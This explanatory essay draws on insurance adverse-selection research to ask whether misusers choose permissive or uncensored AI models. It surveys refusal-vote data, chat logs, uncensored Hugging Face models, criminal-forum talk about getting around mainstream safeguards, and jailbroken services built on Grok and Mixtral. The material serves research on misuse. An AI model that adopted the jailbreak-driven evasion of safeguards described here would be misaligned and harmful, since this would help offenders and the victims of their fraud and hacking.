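An annuity pays a regular income for life in return for an upfront sum. The insurer loses money on people who live a long time, so they are the high-risk customers. Moral hazard is probably small, because few people will live much longer just because they have an annuity. So if long-lived people hold a particular kind of annuity, they most likely chose it because they expected to live long.

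*Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Finkelstein and Poterba, 2004) uses the records of 42,054 annuities that a large British company sold between 1981 and 1998, including the date of death of each customer who had died. The company charged people of the same age and sex the same price for the same annuity. About nine tenths of the customers had saved in a type of pension account that required them to buy an annuity, and the rest bought voluntarily.

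The annuities differed in three features that should matter to people who know something about how long they will live:

- The size of the first year's payment. A larger income for life is worth more to someone who expects to live long.
- Back-loading. Some annuities pay a level sum, while others rise with inflation or by a fixed percentage each year. Rising payments favour people who live to collect the later ones.
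- Payments to the estate. With a guaranteed annuity, the company keeps paying for a set number of years even if the customer dies. This is worth more to someone who expects to die soon.

The table gives the percentage-point difference each feature made to a customer's chance of dying within five years of buying. It includes the difference between men and women for comparison.

| Feature | Compulsory market | Voluntary market |
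|---|---|---|
| Payments rise with inflation (compared with level payments) | 5.3 lower | 18.5 lower |
| Payments rise by a fixed percentage (compared with level payments) | 7.2 lower | 15.2 lower |
| Guaranteed payments (compared with no payments to the estate) | 0.7 higher | 4.6 higher |
| Each extra £1,000 in the first year's payment | 0.3 lower | 0.3 higher |
| Being male (compared with female) | 4.4 higher | 4.4 higher |

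Annuity buyers who chose rising payments lived much longer than similar buyers who chose level ones, and this gap was larger than the one between women and men. Buyers sorted themselves less strongly by guarantee, and in the compulsory market this sorting was clear only among those who chose a ten-year guarantee, the longest on sale there. The size of the payment was barely related to how long buyers lived, and in the voluntary market those with larger payments died slightly sooner. This surprised Finkelstein and Poterba, since richer people tend to live longer and might be expected to buy larger annuities.

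Most earlier researchers had looked for selection only in the amount of cover people bought. Finkelstein and Poterba found a lot of selection in the market they studied, but they would have found almost none if they had looked only at the amount of cover.

A permissive AI model also differs from a strict one in several ways at once. It may refuse less in one subject, keep fewer records, cost less or give worse answers. Misusers could care a lot about one of these differences and little about the others. If a provider found that misusers were no more common among people who had loosened a general filter for offensive language, it would learn little about who wants fewer refusals on hacking. The provider needs a separate test for each subject in which it loosens refusals and for any difference in how closely it monitors users.

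### When the safest people buy the most cover

In *The Market for "Lemons"* and in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, some customers want an offer more than others do because of hidden risk. People also differ in how cautious they are, and caution can reverse the pattern. In *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets* (de Meza and Webb, 2001), people who don't much mind taking risks take few precautions, so they have more accidents, but they also see little point in insurance. Cautious people take precautions and buy insurance, so the people who insure can be lower-risk than those who don't, which is called advantageous selection.

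Some reckless people still buy insurance in this model because cautious customers keep premiums low. A tax on insurance would drive the reckless buyers out, since they value the cover least. De Meza and Webb show that, when insurers have administrative costs, such a tax can make some people better off and nobody worse off. A fee for a permissive AI model would similarly remove misusers only if they valued the model less than its other users did. The fraudster in the earlier example valued the refused answers exactly as much as the security researcher did, so a higher price would not drive him out first.

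Finkelstein and McGarry (2006), in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, found opposing kinds of selection in American long-term care insurance, which helps pay for nursing homes. They used a survey of older people whose average age in 1995 was 78. On average, respondents put their chance of moving into a nursing home within five years at 18%, and 16% did move into one.

Finkelstein and McGarry then controlled for what insurers would have known about each person, using the companies' application forms and the industry's own model of nursing-home use. People who thought they were more likely to enter a nursing home were still more likely to enter one, so they knew something about their risk that insurers didn't. They were also more likely to have insurance, which 11% of the sample did. Yet the insured were no more likely than the uninsured to enter a nursing home.

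A second, more cautious group of buyers explains the puzzle. Wealthier people, and people who wore seat belts or made more use of preventive health care, were more likely to have insurance and less likely to need a nursing home. In an invented example, half of the buyers are worried about their health and 26% of them enter a nursing home, while the other half are just cautious and 6% of them do. The average for buyers is 16%, the same as in the whole sample. A positive correlation test would find no link between having insurance and entering a nursing home, although half the buyers bought insurance because they knew they were high-risk.

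Caution might also explain why people who buy annuities and people who buy life insurance both live longer than average. Living longer makes annuity buyers high-risk customers, but it makes life insurance buyers low-risk ones, because life insurance pays out when they die. Finkelstein and McGarry suggest that cautious or wealthy people buy both products and also live longer. The same trait would then look like adverse selection in the annuity market and advantageous selection in the life insurance market.

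The correlation is strongly negative in another American market, Medigap. Medigap is private insurance for costs not covered by Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people. In *Sources of Advantageous Selection*, Fang, Keane and Silverman (2008) found that people with Medigap spent on average $4,000 less on medical care than people without it, after allowing for differences in Medigap prices. When they compared people in similar health, those with Medigap spent $2,000 more. Healthier people were evidently more likely to buy it. The extra $2,000 does not prove adverse selection, though, because people may see doctors more often when insurance pays.

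Fang and colleagues looked for traits that could explain why healthy people bought more Medigap. Income, education, how long people expected to live and how far ahead they planned their finances all mattered, but attitudes to risk did not seem to. Cognitive ability was particularly important, perhaps because many older people find the rules of Medicare and Medigap hard to understand. Among people similar in all these traits, those who expected higher medical costs were more likely to buy, as the standard theory predicts.

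Both kinds of trait have counterparts among AI users. A cautious security firm may apply for an approved permissive tier because it wants written permission for its work, while a careless one may not bother. Technical skill could matter as much as cognitive ability did for Medigap, because people have to know that an uncensored model exists, and perhaps how to run it, before they can choose it. If lawful professionals have more of this skill than most misusers, they will be overrepresented on such models for reasons unrelated to intent. The least skilled misusers, who may have the most to gain from a model's help, could be among the last to leave the strict default. But some criminals are skilled, and we can't learn from insurance data how skill is spread among misusers.

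### People who stick with an old choice

All these comparisons depend on people having chosen the contract they hold, but many people simply keep the one they have. *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel, 2011) examines how this inertia affects sorting. It uses the health plan choices of 8,000 employees at one company, where the premium for comprehensive cover rose from one year to the next.

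In LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), Handel compares two groups of about 1,500 employees each, with almost identical demographics. Employees who joined the company in the year of the price increase had to choose a plan at the new prices, while those who had joined a year earlier would keep their existing plan unless they acted. The newest employees were much less likely to choose comprehensive cover, so many of the others were probably keeping it out of habit. Handel estimated that employees gave up an average of $2,032 a year by not moving to the plan that suited them best.

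In Handel's model, nudging people towards better plan choices helped as long as premiums stayed the same. But healthy employees who stayed in the comprehensive plan out of habit had been holding down its average cost, and if they left, the premium would rise for everyone who remained. Once Handel let premiums adjust, the nudge doubled the existing losses from adverse selection.

The effect of a nudge on a refusal menu depends on which model people have stayed with out of inertia. In the starting case of the earlier example, the strict model was probably the default, and 80% of misusers and 5% of other users had switched to the permissive one. Suppose the strict model's refusals began to mention the permissive option. If misusers already knew about it, and the share of harmless users who switch rose from 5% to 8%, these better-informed choices would lower the permissive model's misuse rate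 from 1.58% to 0.99%.

If the permissive model is the default, a nudge has the effect that Handel found. In our example, 95% of harmless users and 99% of misusers stayed on the permissive model when it was the default. If a reminder moved half of those harmless users to the strict model but no misusers, the permissive model's misuse rate would roughly double, from 0.10% to 0.21%. With either nudge, the number of misusers on the permissive model would stay the same.

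### What the test would need in AI

A positive correlation test on a refusal menu would first require users who look alike to the provider, which may know a customer's country, employer, payment method and past use. On a gated menu, comparing everyone on the permissive tier with the general public would mix up the users' choices with the provider's. Insurance researchers would have the same problem if they ignored the applicants whom insurers turn away.

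OpenAI's Daybreak menu allows a cleaner comparison because approved customers must still switch on reduced refusals. A researcher could compare approved people who use the setting with approved people in similar jobs who leave it off. That would show whether the setting sorts people who have already passed the check, but it would not cover misusers who never applied. British annuities had a similar gap. Men aged 65 who bought one voluntarily could expect to live 20% longer than other men of that age, so much of the selection happened before anyone compared contracts.

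The researcher would also need a record of choices that users made themselves. That excludes people whose app's developer set the filters and people who have never opened the settings menu. New customers who have to pick an option when they sign up would be the most informative group, as new employees were in Handel's study. If the menu spans the whole market, no single company can observe both the users who chose strict models and those who chose permissive ones, and the developer of an open-weight model may observe neither.

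The hardest requirement is a measure of misuse that doesn't depend on how closely the provider watches each option. Insurance studies have the same problem when they use claims to measure accidents. In the example population of 1,000,000 users, suppose there is no sorting, so that 0.1% of the users of each model are misusers. The permissive model has 50,000 users, including 50 misusers, and the strict model has 950,000, including 950. If the provider catches 80% of misusers on the permissive model and 20% on the strict one, it will find 40 and 190. The misuse rate will appear to be 0.08% on the permissive model and 0.02% on the strict one, a fourfold difference caused entirely by the monitoring.

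Running the same classifier over a random sample of conversations from both models would remove some of this bias, but not all of it, because misusers have more reason to disguise a request on a model that refuses plain ones. Counting flagged requests instead of users would create another distortion, since a refused misuser may rephrase the same request ten times. The nearest equivalent to an injury accident would be harm that is discovered outside the provider, such as a fraud that victims report and investigators trace to an account. Even this measure would undercount misuse of the most permissive models, because investigators will often be unable to trace harm to a model on someone's own computer.

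A researcher could better distinguish sorting from moral hazard by looking at what people asked for before they had access to the permissive option. If those who later chose it were already sending more harmful requests, access cannot have caused that earlier difference.

Misuse is much rarer than car accidents or moves into nursing homes, so a small trial of a new tier could miss sorting strong enough to double the misuse rate. Suppose a trial covers 10,000 people on each option and finds 20 misusers on the permissive option and 10 on the strict one. If the true rates were equal, chance alone would divide 30 misusers at least that unevenly about one time in ten.

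## Do users with risky requests choose permissive models?

AI companies rarely publish the data needed for a positive correlation test. Researchers have instead studied votes on a website that compares models, logs of conversations that users agreed to release or shared publicly, and usage figures from a company that resells access to many models.

These sources show what people ask for, but rarely why they ask. A risky request is one on a topic that safeguards often restrict, such as sex, violence, drugs or hacking. Someone might send one for a novel, a joke, a security job or a crime, and only the crime counts as misuse. A permissive model could therefore receive far more risky requests than a strict one without a higher misuse rate, if the extra requests come from people who want harmless things that other models refuse.

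### How much users dislike refusals

On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier to recognise refusals and to separate ethical ones, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as not giving today's gold price because the model has no access to it. The classifier was right about 88% of the time on answers it was not trained on.

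Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers, while answers that voiced an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27%, so voters objected much less to a warning than to a refusal.

Most ethical refusals were responses to fairly mild requests. OpenAI's moderation tool, which labels text as sexual, violent, hateful and so on, flagged only 30% of the prompts that received an ethical refusal. The other 70% included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The table shows how ethical refusals fared with different kinds of prompt. A prompt can appear in more than one category.

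| Prompt | Number | Refusal won | Refusal lost | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |
| Flagged for any reason | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Illicit activity | 443 | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| Hate | 41 | 17% | 44% | 39% |
| Violence | 234 | 5% | 57% | 38% |
| Sexual content | 42 | 5% | 57% | 38% |

Pasch concludes that users accept refusals more readily when a request is clearly inappropriate. If people with the most harmful requests minded refusals least, they would have less reason than others to switch to a permissive model, and the link between risky requests and the choice of a permissive model would be weaker than the theory suggests.

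But the pattern may arise simply because both models often refuse to help with a crime, and many voters call two refusals a tie. About half of the comparisons on illicit prompts ended in ties, but the table does not separate out the cases in which both models refused. Some visitors were probably also testing the models' safeguards, and may have voted for a refusal because they had no use for the answer. Pasch's data also can't be used to test the finding in *Let Them Down Easy!* that motivation hardly matters, because the votes don't show why anyone wanted the answer.

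### From votes to market shares

Users lose nothing by voting against a refusal, but switching to a permissive model may mean getting worse answers. Kireyev and Vitorino's choice model includes this trade-off and whether users send risky prompts at all. They estimated it from LMArena votes and used it to calculate how moderation policies affect market shares. They conclude that strict moderation by proprietary models lets lower-quality open-source models compete for risky prompts. If all models had to follow the same moderation policy, the market could become more concentrated in favour of proprietary models.

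For example, suppose 90% of prompts are harmless and 10% are risky. Users choose proprietary models for 80% of the harmless prompts because those models give better answers, but for only 30% of the risky ones because the models often refuse. The overall proprietary share is 75%. If every model refused the same requests, users would choose on quality alone, and the proprietary share would rise to 80%. It would rise whether the shared policy was strict or loose, although a loose one would give misusers access to better models.

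The result supports the idea that refusals push risky prompts towards permissive models, but it doesn't show users switching models. Voters don't know which models they are comparing, so the market shares are estimates from the choice model. The study's "risky prompt segment" is a group of prompts rather than people. One person could take an occasional risky prompt to an open-source model and do everything else on a proprietary one.

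### What people sent to each model in 2023

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence of what people sent to different models. It contains a million conversations from the website that became LMArena, collected between April and August 2023 from about 210,000 internet addresses. The site offered 25 models, free and without registration. Visitors could pick one model, pick two to compare, or get two at random.

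The researchers ran OpenAI's moderation tool on every message. They also tested how permissive six of the models were, using 50 prompts from conversations in which people had tried to get past a model's safeguards. The table compares each model's result on that test with how often users sent it messages that the tool flagged.

| Model | Test prompts that drew a flagged answer | Conversations | Share with a flagged user message |
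|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 16% | 29,971 | 2.8% |
| Claude 2 | 18% | 2,241 | 3.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 7,578 | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 7,304 | 5.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 66% | 490,712 | 3.2% |
| Alpaca-13B | 74% | 62,469 | 4.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | Not tested | 31,111 | 22.8% |

Among the six tested models, the rate of flagged messages (last column) barely rises with permissiveness (first column), though it should if people with risky requests sought out permissive models. GPT-4 received flagged messages about as often as Alpaca-13B, which was far more permissive. Vicuna-13B was also permissive, but its rate was slightly lower than Claude 2's. However, Vicuna-13B was the site's default model, so many of its users had not chosen it.

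Vicuna-33B is the exception, with a rate seven times that of Vicuna-13B. Both models came from the same family and had little safety training, so permissiveness alone can't explain the gap. People who wanted explicit material may have looked for the most capable model that would write it. Or a few people may have sent Vicuna-33B the same prompts many times, which would raise its rate because the figures include duplicates. The public data can't rule this out because they do not identify users.

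Either way, the demand was mainly for sexual content, which accounted for 93% of the conversations in which the tool flagged Vicuna-33B's answers. The version used in 2023 had categories for sexual content, harassment, hate, violence and self-harm, but none for fraud or hacking, so it would flag an explicit love story but could miss a politely worded request for a phishing email.

A permissive model can therefore have many more flagged messages than a strict one without having more misuse. Suppose each model has 10,000 conversations, 10 of which come from misusers. If the tool flags 300 conversations on the strict model and 2,000 on the permissive one, the permissive model looks almost seven times as risky, but its misuse rate is the same.

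### Did the models attract these users or provoke them?

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examines why models differed, using the 777,453 English conversations in the same collection. The researchers counted user messages that the moderation tool had flagged for harassment or hate. Among the 24 models with enough data, the share of conversations with such a message ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5-3B, a small open model.

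Zeng and colleagues then separated each user's first message from later ones. Users send their first message before the model has answered, so differences in first messages should reflect who came to the model and what they already meant to ask. The rates varied much more between models for first messages than for later ones. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was 1.14 for first messages and 0.44 for later ones. Many people had sent identical first messages, but the coefficient for first messages was still 0.88 after the researchers removed the repeats. They concluded that the rates differed mainly because the models attracted different users.

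This is the best evidence of sorting in the public logs, but it has two gaps. The released data do not show which conversations used a randomly assigned model, which the user can't have chosen for its permissiveness. They also do not show whether the same people adapted their prompts to the model. Someone might have asked an open model for offensive jokes and asked Claude for help with an essay because they expected Claude to refuse the jokes. The logs would look the same if two different people had each chosen a model. If one person made both requests, the permissive model changed what that person asked for, which is closer to moral hazard than to selection.

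The website's records could help. When the site assigned unnamed models at random, first messages should have been equally risky for every model, apart from chance. If the differences were larger than chance would explain when visitors picked the model, they would come from the visitors' choices, but this still wouldn't distinguish people who chose a different model from people who changed their prompts.

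The differences were also only loosely related to how strict the models were. Vicuna-7B had one of the four lowest rates despite its limited safety training, and ChatGLM-6B, which had been tuned for conversation, had one of the four highest. Refusals can inflate the rate on a strict model. The odds that a user's next message contained flagged harassment or hate were about 1.8 times as high after a refusal, with other features of the conversation held constant.

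The harassment label is also weak evidence of intent. The researchers also searched for hostile messages with their own list of phrases. An AI model then checked 223 messages that the moderation tool had flagged but the list had missed, and judged only 8% to be aimed at the assistant. Most of the others asked for offensive material, such as racist jokes or stories, which doesn't show that the sender planned serious harm.

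### Newer logs from commercial chatbots

The 2023 data mostly cover models that are now obsolete, on a site that people visited to test them. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 142,808 conversations that users of five commercial chatbots made public through shared links, most of them between April 2023 and October 2025.

The share of conversations with a flagged user message was similar on four of the services: 7.9% on Gemini, 7.5% on ChatGPT, 7.1% on Grok and 6.1% on Claude. Perplexity's share was only 1.7%, probably because people use it mainly as a search engine. The tool flagged Grok's answers in 8.1% of conversations, more than on any other service. If Grok's looser answers had drawn many people with risky requests, its users should have had a higher rate of flagged messages than ChatGPT's. Their rate was higher when counted by individual message, at 4.0% compared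 with 2.8%, but not when counted by conversation. Gemini's users were also almost level with Grok's by message, at 3.8%.

These figures suggest little sorting among the big commercial chatbots, but they may miss the users who matter most, because people are unlikely to publish a conversation that could embarrass or incriminate them. The Claude figures also come from only 946 conversations, and the researchers collected data from the services over different periods.

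The way researchers collect conversations can matter more than which chatbot people used. Another collection, WildChat, contains conversations that people let researchers release in return for free access to ChatGPT. Yan and colleagues report that the moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 2.8% of ChatGPT users' messages in their own collection. Both figures are for ChatGPT, so a choice between providers can't explain the gap. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which uses both collections, warns that comparisons between them also mix different model versions. A researcher who took the strict model's users from one collection and the permissive model's from another could easily mistake such a gap for sorting.

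### Why open models get so much roleplay

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) examined OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Unlike LMArena's votes, these records show which of hundreds of models customers chose to use, and most of those choices cost money. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens. Roleplay made up about 52% of open-weight use, and programming 15–20%. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of the use of Anthropic's models, and roleplay very little.

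The study's roleplay category covers interactive games, character chats, fiction and adult material, and is not the same as misuse. Across all models, almost 60% of roleplay tokens were for role-playing games, 15.6% for writers' resources and 15.4% for adult content. If open models had the same mix, adult content would make up about 8% of their total use, and most of that would be legal.

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open models for roleplay partly because content filters restrict them less. That is plausible, since a strict model might refuse to write a violent or sexual scene. But the researchers did not measure refusals, and proprietary models still handled 42% of roleplay tokens in late 2025, so plenty of roleplay was possible without a permissive model. Most roleplay on open models also probably used ordinary versions, since Sokhansanj found only one uncensored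 model on OpenRouter that October.

Price is another possible explanation. At the average prices customers paid, someone whose character chats used 10 million tokens a month would have spent about $20 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $4 on DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model. Across all models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But that average combines companies, which may hardly notice the cost, with hobbyists who pay for their own entertainment. Roleplay was one of the cheapest categories and one of the largest, so price may matter more there than it does on average.

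Low prices and open weights alone don't attract roleplay, though. DeepSeek and Qwen are both cheap, open-weight model families from China. Roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's use, while programming made up 40–60% of Qwen's. Users evidently also cared about what each model did well.

Creative freedom can mean more than a lack of refusals. Developers can adjust an open model to stay in character or write in a particular style, and by late 2025 they were releasing models made for roleplay. Proprietary models' share of roleplay tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late that year. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the change to better alternatives, and they report no sign that proprietary models had become stricter. To isolate the effect of refusals, a researcher would need to compare models with similar prices and writing ability but different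 refusal rates.

The study is also limited because the researchers never saw the prompts. The topic labels come from about 0.25% of them, all from customers who had agreed to analysis in return for a discount. People who wanted to hide their requests might well decline that offer. The percentages count tokens rather than people, so a few users with very long conversations could account for much of the roleplay. OpenRouter also has no record of models that people run on their own computers.

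None of these studies covers a gated menu. OpenAI and Anthropic can see what customers approved for reduced refusals ask for, but neither appears to have published a comparison of these requests with those from its other users.

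## Which models do criminals and extremists use?

Most offenders who use AI seem to use the same mainstream models as everyone else. A smaller group uses uncensored models, especially for sexual material that the big providers refuse to produce. Few offenders will tell researchers which model they use, so the evidence comes from the uncensored products available, conversations on criminal forums, and cases that investigators and AI companies have uncovered.

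### The supply of uncensored models

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched for uncensored models among the more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. Testing them all would have taken too long, and many had incomplete descriptions. But the descriptions often named the training data or the older model that a developer had started from, so the researchers used these details to link 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets in a network. They labelled 2,436 of the models and 171 of the datasets as censored or uncensored, then trained a program to infer the other labels from the links. For example, a model is probably uncensored if a developer made it by training an uncensored model further on toxic data.

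The program identified 11,598 uncensored models, and it classified models with known labels correctly about 99% of the time. About three quarters of the 11,598 are compressed copies of existing models, so the total overstates their variety. The total is also not a measure of how common uncensored models are on Hugging Face, because Lin and colleagues found most of their 17,104 candidates by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW".

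The download figures are a poor guide to misuse. Mistral-7B-v0.1 tops the list with almost 20 million downloads. It is an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral AI, which other developers build on, and it counts as uncensored because it never had safeguards. Seven general-purpose models from Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI account for about 40% of all the downloads, and most people who downloaded them probably used them lawfully.

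Developers described 3,446 of the models as suitable for sexual role-play and only 413 as suitable for offensive cybersecurity. Lin and colleagues also confirmed that 52 of 853 web applications advertising uncensored services used an uncensored model. Thirty-seven of those 52 offered sexual role-play, and only 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers treat both as cybercrime, although much sexual role-play is legal. Some is illegal, such as the prompts involving child sexual abuse that one service, Muah.AI, reportedly hosted.

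About 71% of these 52 services also offered mainstream models that were censored or closed. Muah.AI charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month, and its more expensive plans included stronger models such as GPT-4. Some customers who already had a model that rarely refused were therefore paying extra for a more capable one.

Lin and colleagues found little trade in uncensored models on three criminal forums. Only 32 of the 16,106 listings they collected involved such a model, and 12 of those shared instructions or recommendations instead of promoting an application. However, they searched for the names of known models, so they would have missed sellers who kept the name secret.

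### What people discuss on criminal forums

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* counts how often forum users mentioned different AI models during 2025. They mentioned ChatGPT 6.5 times as often as any other model. WormGPT, a name that several sellers have used for AI services aimed at criminals, was the tenth most mentioned.

CrowdStrike, a security company, attributes ChatGPT's lead mainly to its general popularity. Some people also wrote "ChatGPT" when they meant any chatbot, and mentions of a model tended to rise when it had a new release or an outage. A complaint about an outage suggests that someone on the forum uses ChatGPT, but not that they use it for crime. The count also includes mentions by forum users who are not criminals. CrowdStrike acknowledges this in the report but not on the web page that promotes it, which presents the 550% figure as a fact about "criminal forums".

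BI.ZONE, which also sells security products, analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground sites for *Dark AI* (2026). Over 77% were about getting around the restrictions of public models, and 22% were about uncensored models. Many misusers evidently run into refusals, as the theory of sorting assumes, but they often stay with the strict model and try to make it comply instead of moving to a permissive one.

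The share of offenders who use public models could be lower than 77%, because people who rely on bypassing safeguards need new advice whenever a provider fixes a weakness, while people with a working uncensored model have less to ask. In the example population of 1,000 misusers, suppose 600 use mainstream models and post about them five times a year, while 400 use uncensored models and post about them twice. Mainstream models would then account for 79% of the posts but 60% of the misusers.

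The most detailed study of these conversations is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), by researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. It drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. The researchers selected 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI and had started between November 2022 and December 2025, and analysed about 3,200 of them closely. They later added discussions up to July 2026.

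The researchers found that offenders had mostly adopted mainstream products. Forum users often asked for free access to uncensored services, but the researchers saw no significant evidence that these services had helped them learn to hack or build working tools. Interest in these services declined after early 2024. From January 2026, large numbers of forum users adopted Claude for programming, just as legitimate programmers were doing.

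After late 2024, however, forum users complained that ways of getting around mainstream safeguards were harder to find and soon stopped working. Some began discussing open-weight models that they could run offline, and many said that DeepSeek refused less than American models did. We would expect this if stricter safeguards push misusers away from mainstream models. But the offline models were slower and generally much less useful, which limited their appeal.

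AI had not transformed most offenders' work, whichever model they used. It mainly saved time for people who could already program, while beginners got more from ready-made scripts. The clearest uses were in businesses that already relied on automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams.

Hughes and colleagues could study only forums that anyone can join, so they may have missed skilled groups that talk in private. They argue that if criminals had found much better AI tools, people would have started selling them or writing guides to them on the forums. That seems reasonable for tools that spread widely, but some capable offenders keep their methods to themselves. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, advanced malware that investigators first took for the work of a team. One developer had built it with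 a commercial AI coding tool and had a working version in about a week. Investigators discovered this only because the developer accidentally exposed internal files.

VoidLink shows how forum research can underestimate how much AI helps the most skilled offenders. The offender in this case used a commercial product, so it isn't evidence that such offenders prefer uncensored models.

### "Uncensored" services that run on mainstream models

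A criminal who pays for an uncensored service may be using a mainstream model. The first version of WormGPT, one such service, appeared in June 2023 and ran on an open model from EleutherAI. Its creator shut it down after press attention, but other sellers reused the name. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two later versions that the security company Cato Networks examined. One ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mistral AI's open-weight model Mixtral. The sellers had adapted these models instead of building their own. Similar services typically cost €60 to €100 a month.

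How well a developer can monitor misuse depends heavily on which model the seller's service is built on. A seller can run Mixtral on a private server, where Mistral AI cannot see the requests. The Grok version sent customers' requests to xAI, which could in principle have recognised the seller's account and closed it. But xAI might have seen only one busy account, even if hundreds of people were using the service.

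BI.ZONE estimates that about 30% of products sold as uncensored are modified public models, and the rest are open-source models with further training. According to Transmit Security's *Which Open-Source AI Models Are Cybercriminals Most Likely to Use?*, Google reported in February 2026 that some supposedly custom-built criminal models were wrappers around commercial services. Hughes and colleagues describe forum users, apparently the developers of a well-known criminal chatbot, who admitted that customers could get the same results elsewhere.

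People who buy these products are trying to choose a permissive model, so their purchases are evidence of demand for one. But when the product secretly runs on a commercial service, their harmful requests still go to a mainstream provider. A researcher who counts customers will therefore find misuse more concentrated among users of permissive models than one who counts which models receive the requests.

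### Why offenders stay, and when they leave

Much of the work in crime is ordinary. A fraudster may need a message translated, a website designed or a coding error explained. Hughes and colleagues found that offenders mostly used AI for such general tasks. A strict model will usually help with these tasks because nothing in the request looks harmful, so the fraudster has little to gain by switching to a permissive one.

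Those who do consider running their own model want to avoid moderation, account bans and surveillance, according to Check Point Research. Forum users estimated the cost at $5,000 to $50,000, depending on the performance they wanted. One seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive".

Suppose a machine costs $10,000 and lasts two years, which works out to about $417 a month before electricity. The fraudster in the earlier example valued the refused answers at $200 a month, so he wouldn't buy the machine for those answers alone. But he might well pay $60 to $100 a month for a service that someone else runs. Hosted uncensored models could therefore attract many offenders who would never set one up at home.

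In the July 2026 Axios article *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, Aaron Walton of the security company Expel says hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open-source models need considerable expertise and computing power. Other experts in the article describe growing underground sales of altered models and AI hacking services, which would reduce the need for both.

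The same offender may also combine several models. According to Transmit Security's summary of OpenAI's 2026 threat report, malicious activity is rarely confined to one platform or model.

People who make sexual abuse material are the clearest example of offenders leaving mainstream models. Hughes and colleagues cite research that found child abuse communities retraining AI models, partly to escape restrictions. They also found a forum user who was charging $1 a picture for fake nude images of real women in 2023, before the controversy over such images from Grok. These offenders have a strong reason to switch because mainstream models would refuse their main request. Fraudsters have less reason to switch because they can get most of what they need from a strict model.

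### How far behind permissive models are

An uncensored model is usually about as capable as the open-weight model it was made from. Offenders who switch to one therefore give up whatever advantage the best closed models have over open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures that advantage by how long open-weight models take to match earlier closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

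The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, put it at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models. The institute had measured six to ten months through most of 2025, so users who switch to open-weight models seem to lose less capability than they did then.

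Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the tests used. The forum analysis *how far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, so the private figure may better reflect the gap on unfamiliar tasks.

The best open-weight model overall may also be a poor choice for a hacker. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights. Removing the model's refusals would not by itself restore that ability. This reduction doesn't explain the wider gap that Epoch AI estimated in cybersecurity, because Epoch AI published its estimate before the model came out.

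Kimi K3.1 Pro is also far too large for a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the best AI models within a year or less of their release. An offender who wants the privacy of a home computer may therefore have to use a less capable model than one who rents access to a larger model. Companies such as Abliteration, which sells access to an altered GLM-5.3, let customers use larger models without buying expensive hardware.

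The lag barely hinders offenders on easy tasks such as writing phishing emails. A hacker attacking well-defended software may need the newest abilities, but even GLM-5.3 is dangerous when someone skilled uses it. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

If the gap stays at six months, open-weight models will be able to do by December whatever the best closed model could first do in June. An offender will then need a strict model only if the plan depends on a capability AI gained in the past six months. Cost, convenience and habit may keep people on strict models for longer.

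### What investigators and AI companies can see

Confirmed cases are better evidence of use than forum posts are. CrowdStrike connects several offenders to particular models:

| Offender | Model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Famous Chollima, a North Korean group | ChatGPT, Gemini and GitHub Copilot | Getting and keeping jobs under false identities |
| Punk Spider, a ransomware group | Gemini and probably DeepSeek | Scripts to steal credentials and destroy evidence |
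| Fancy Bear, a group linked to Russia | Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model | Generating commands for malware |
| Makers of two kinds of ransomware | WormGPT | Encryption code |

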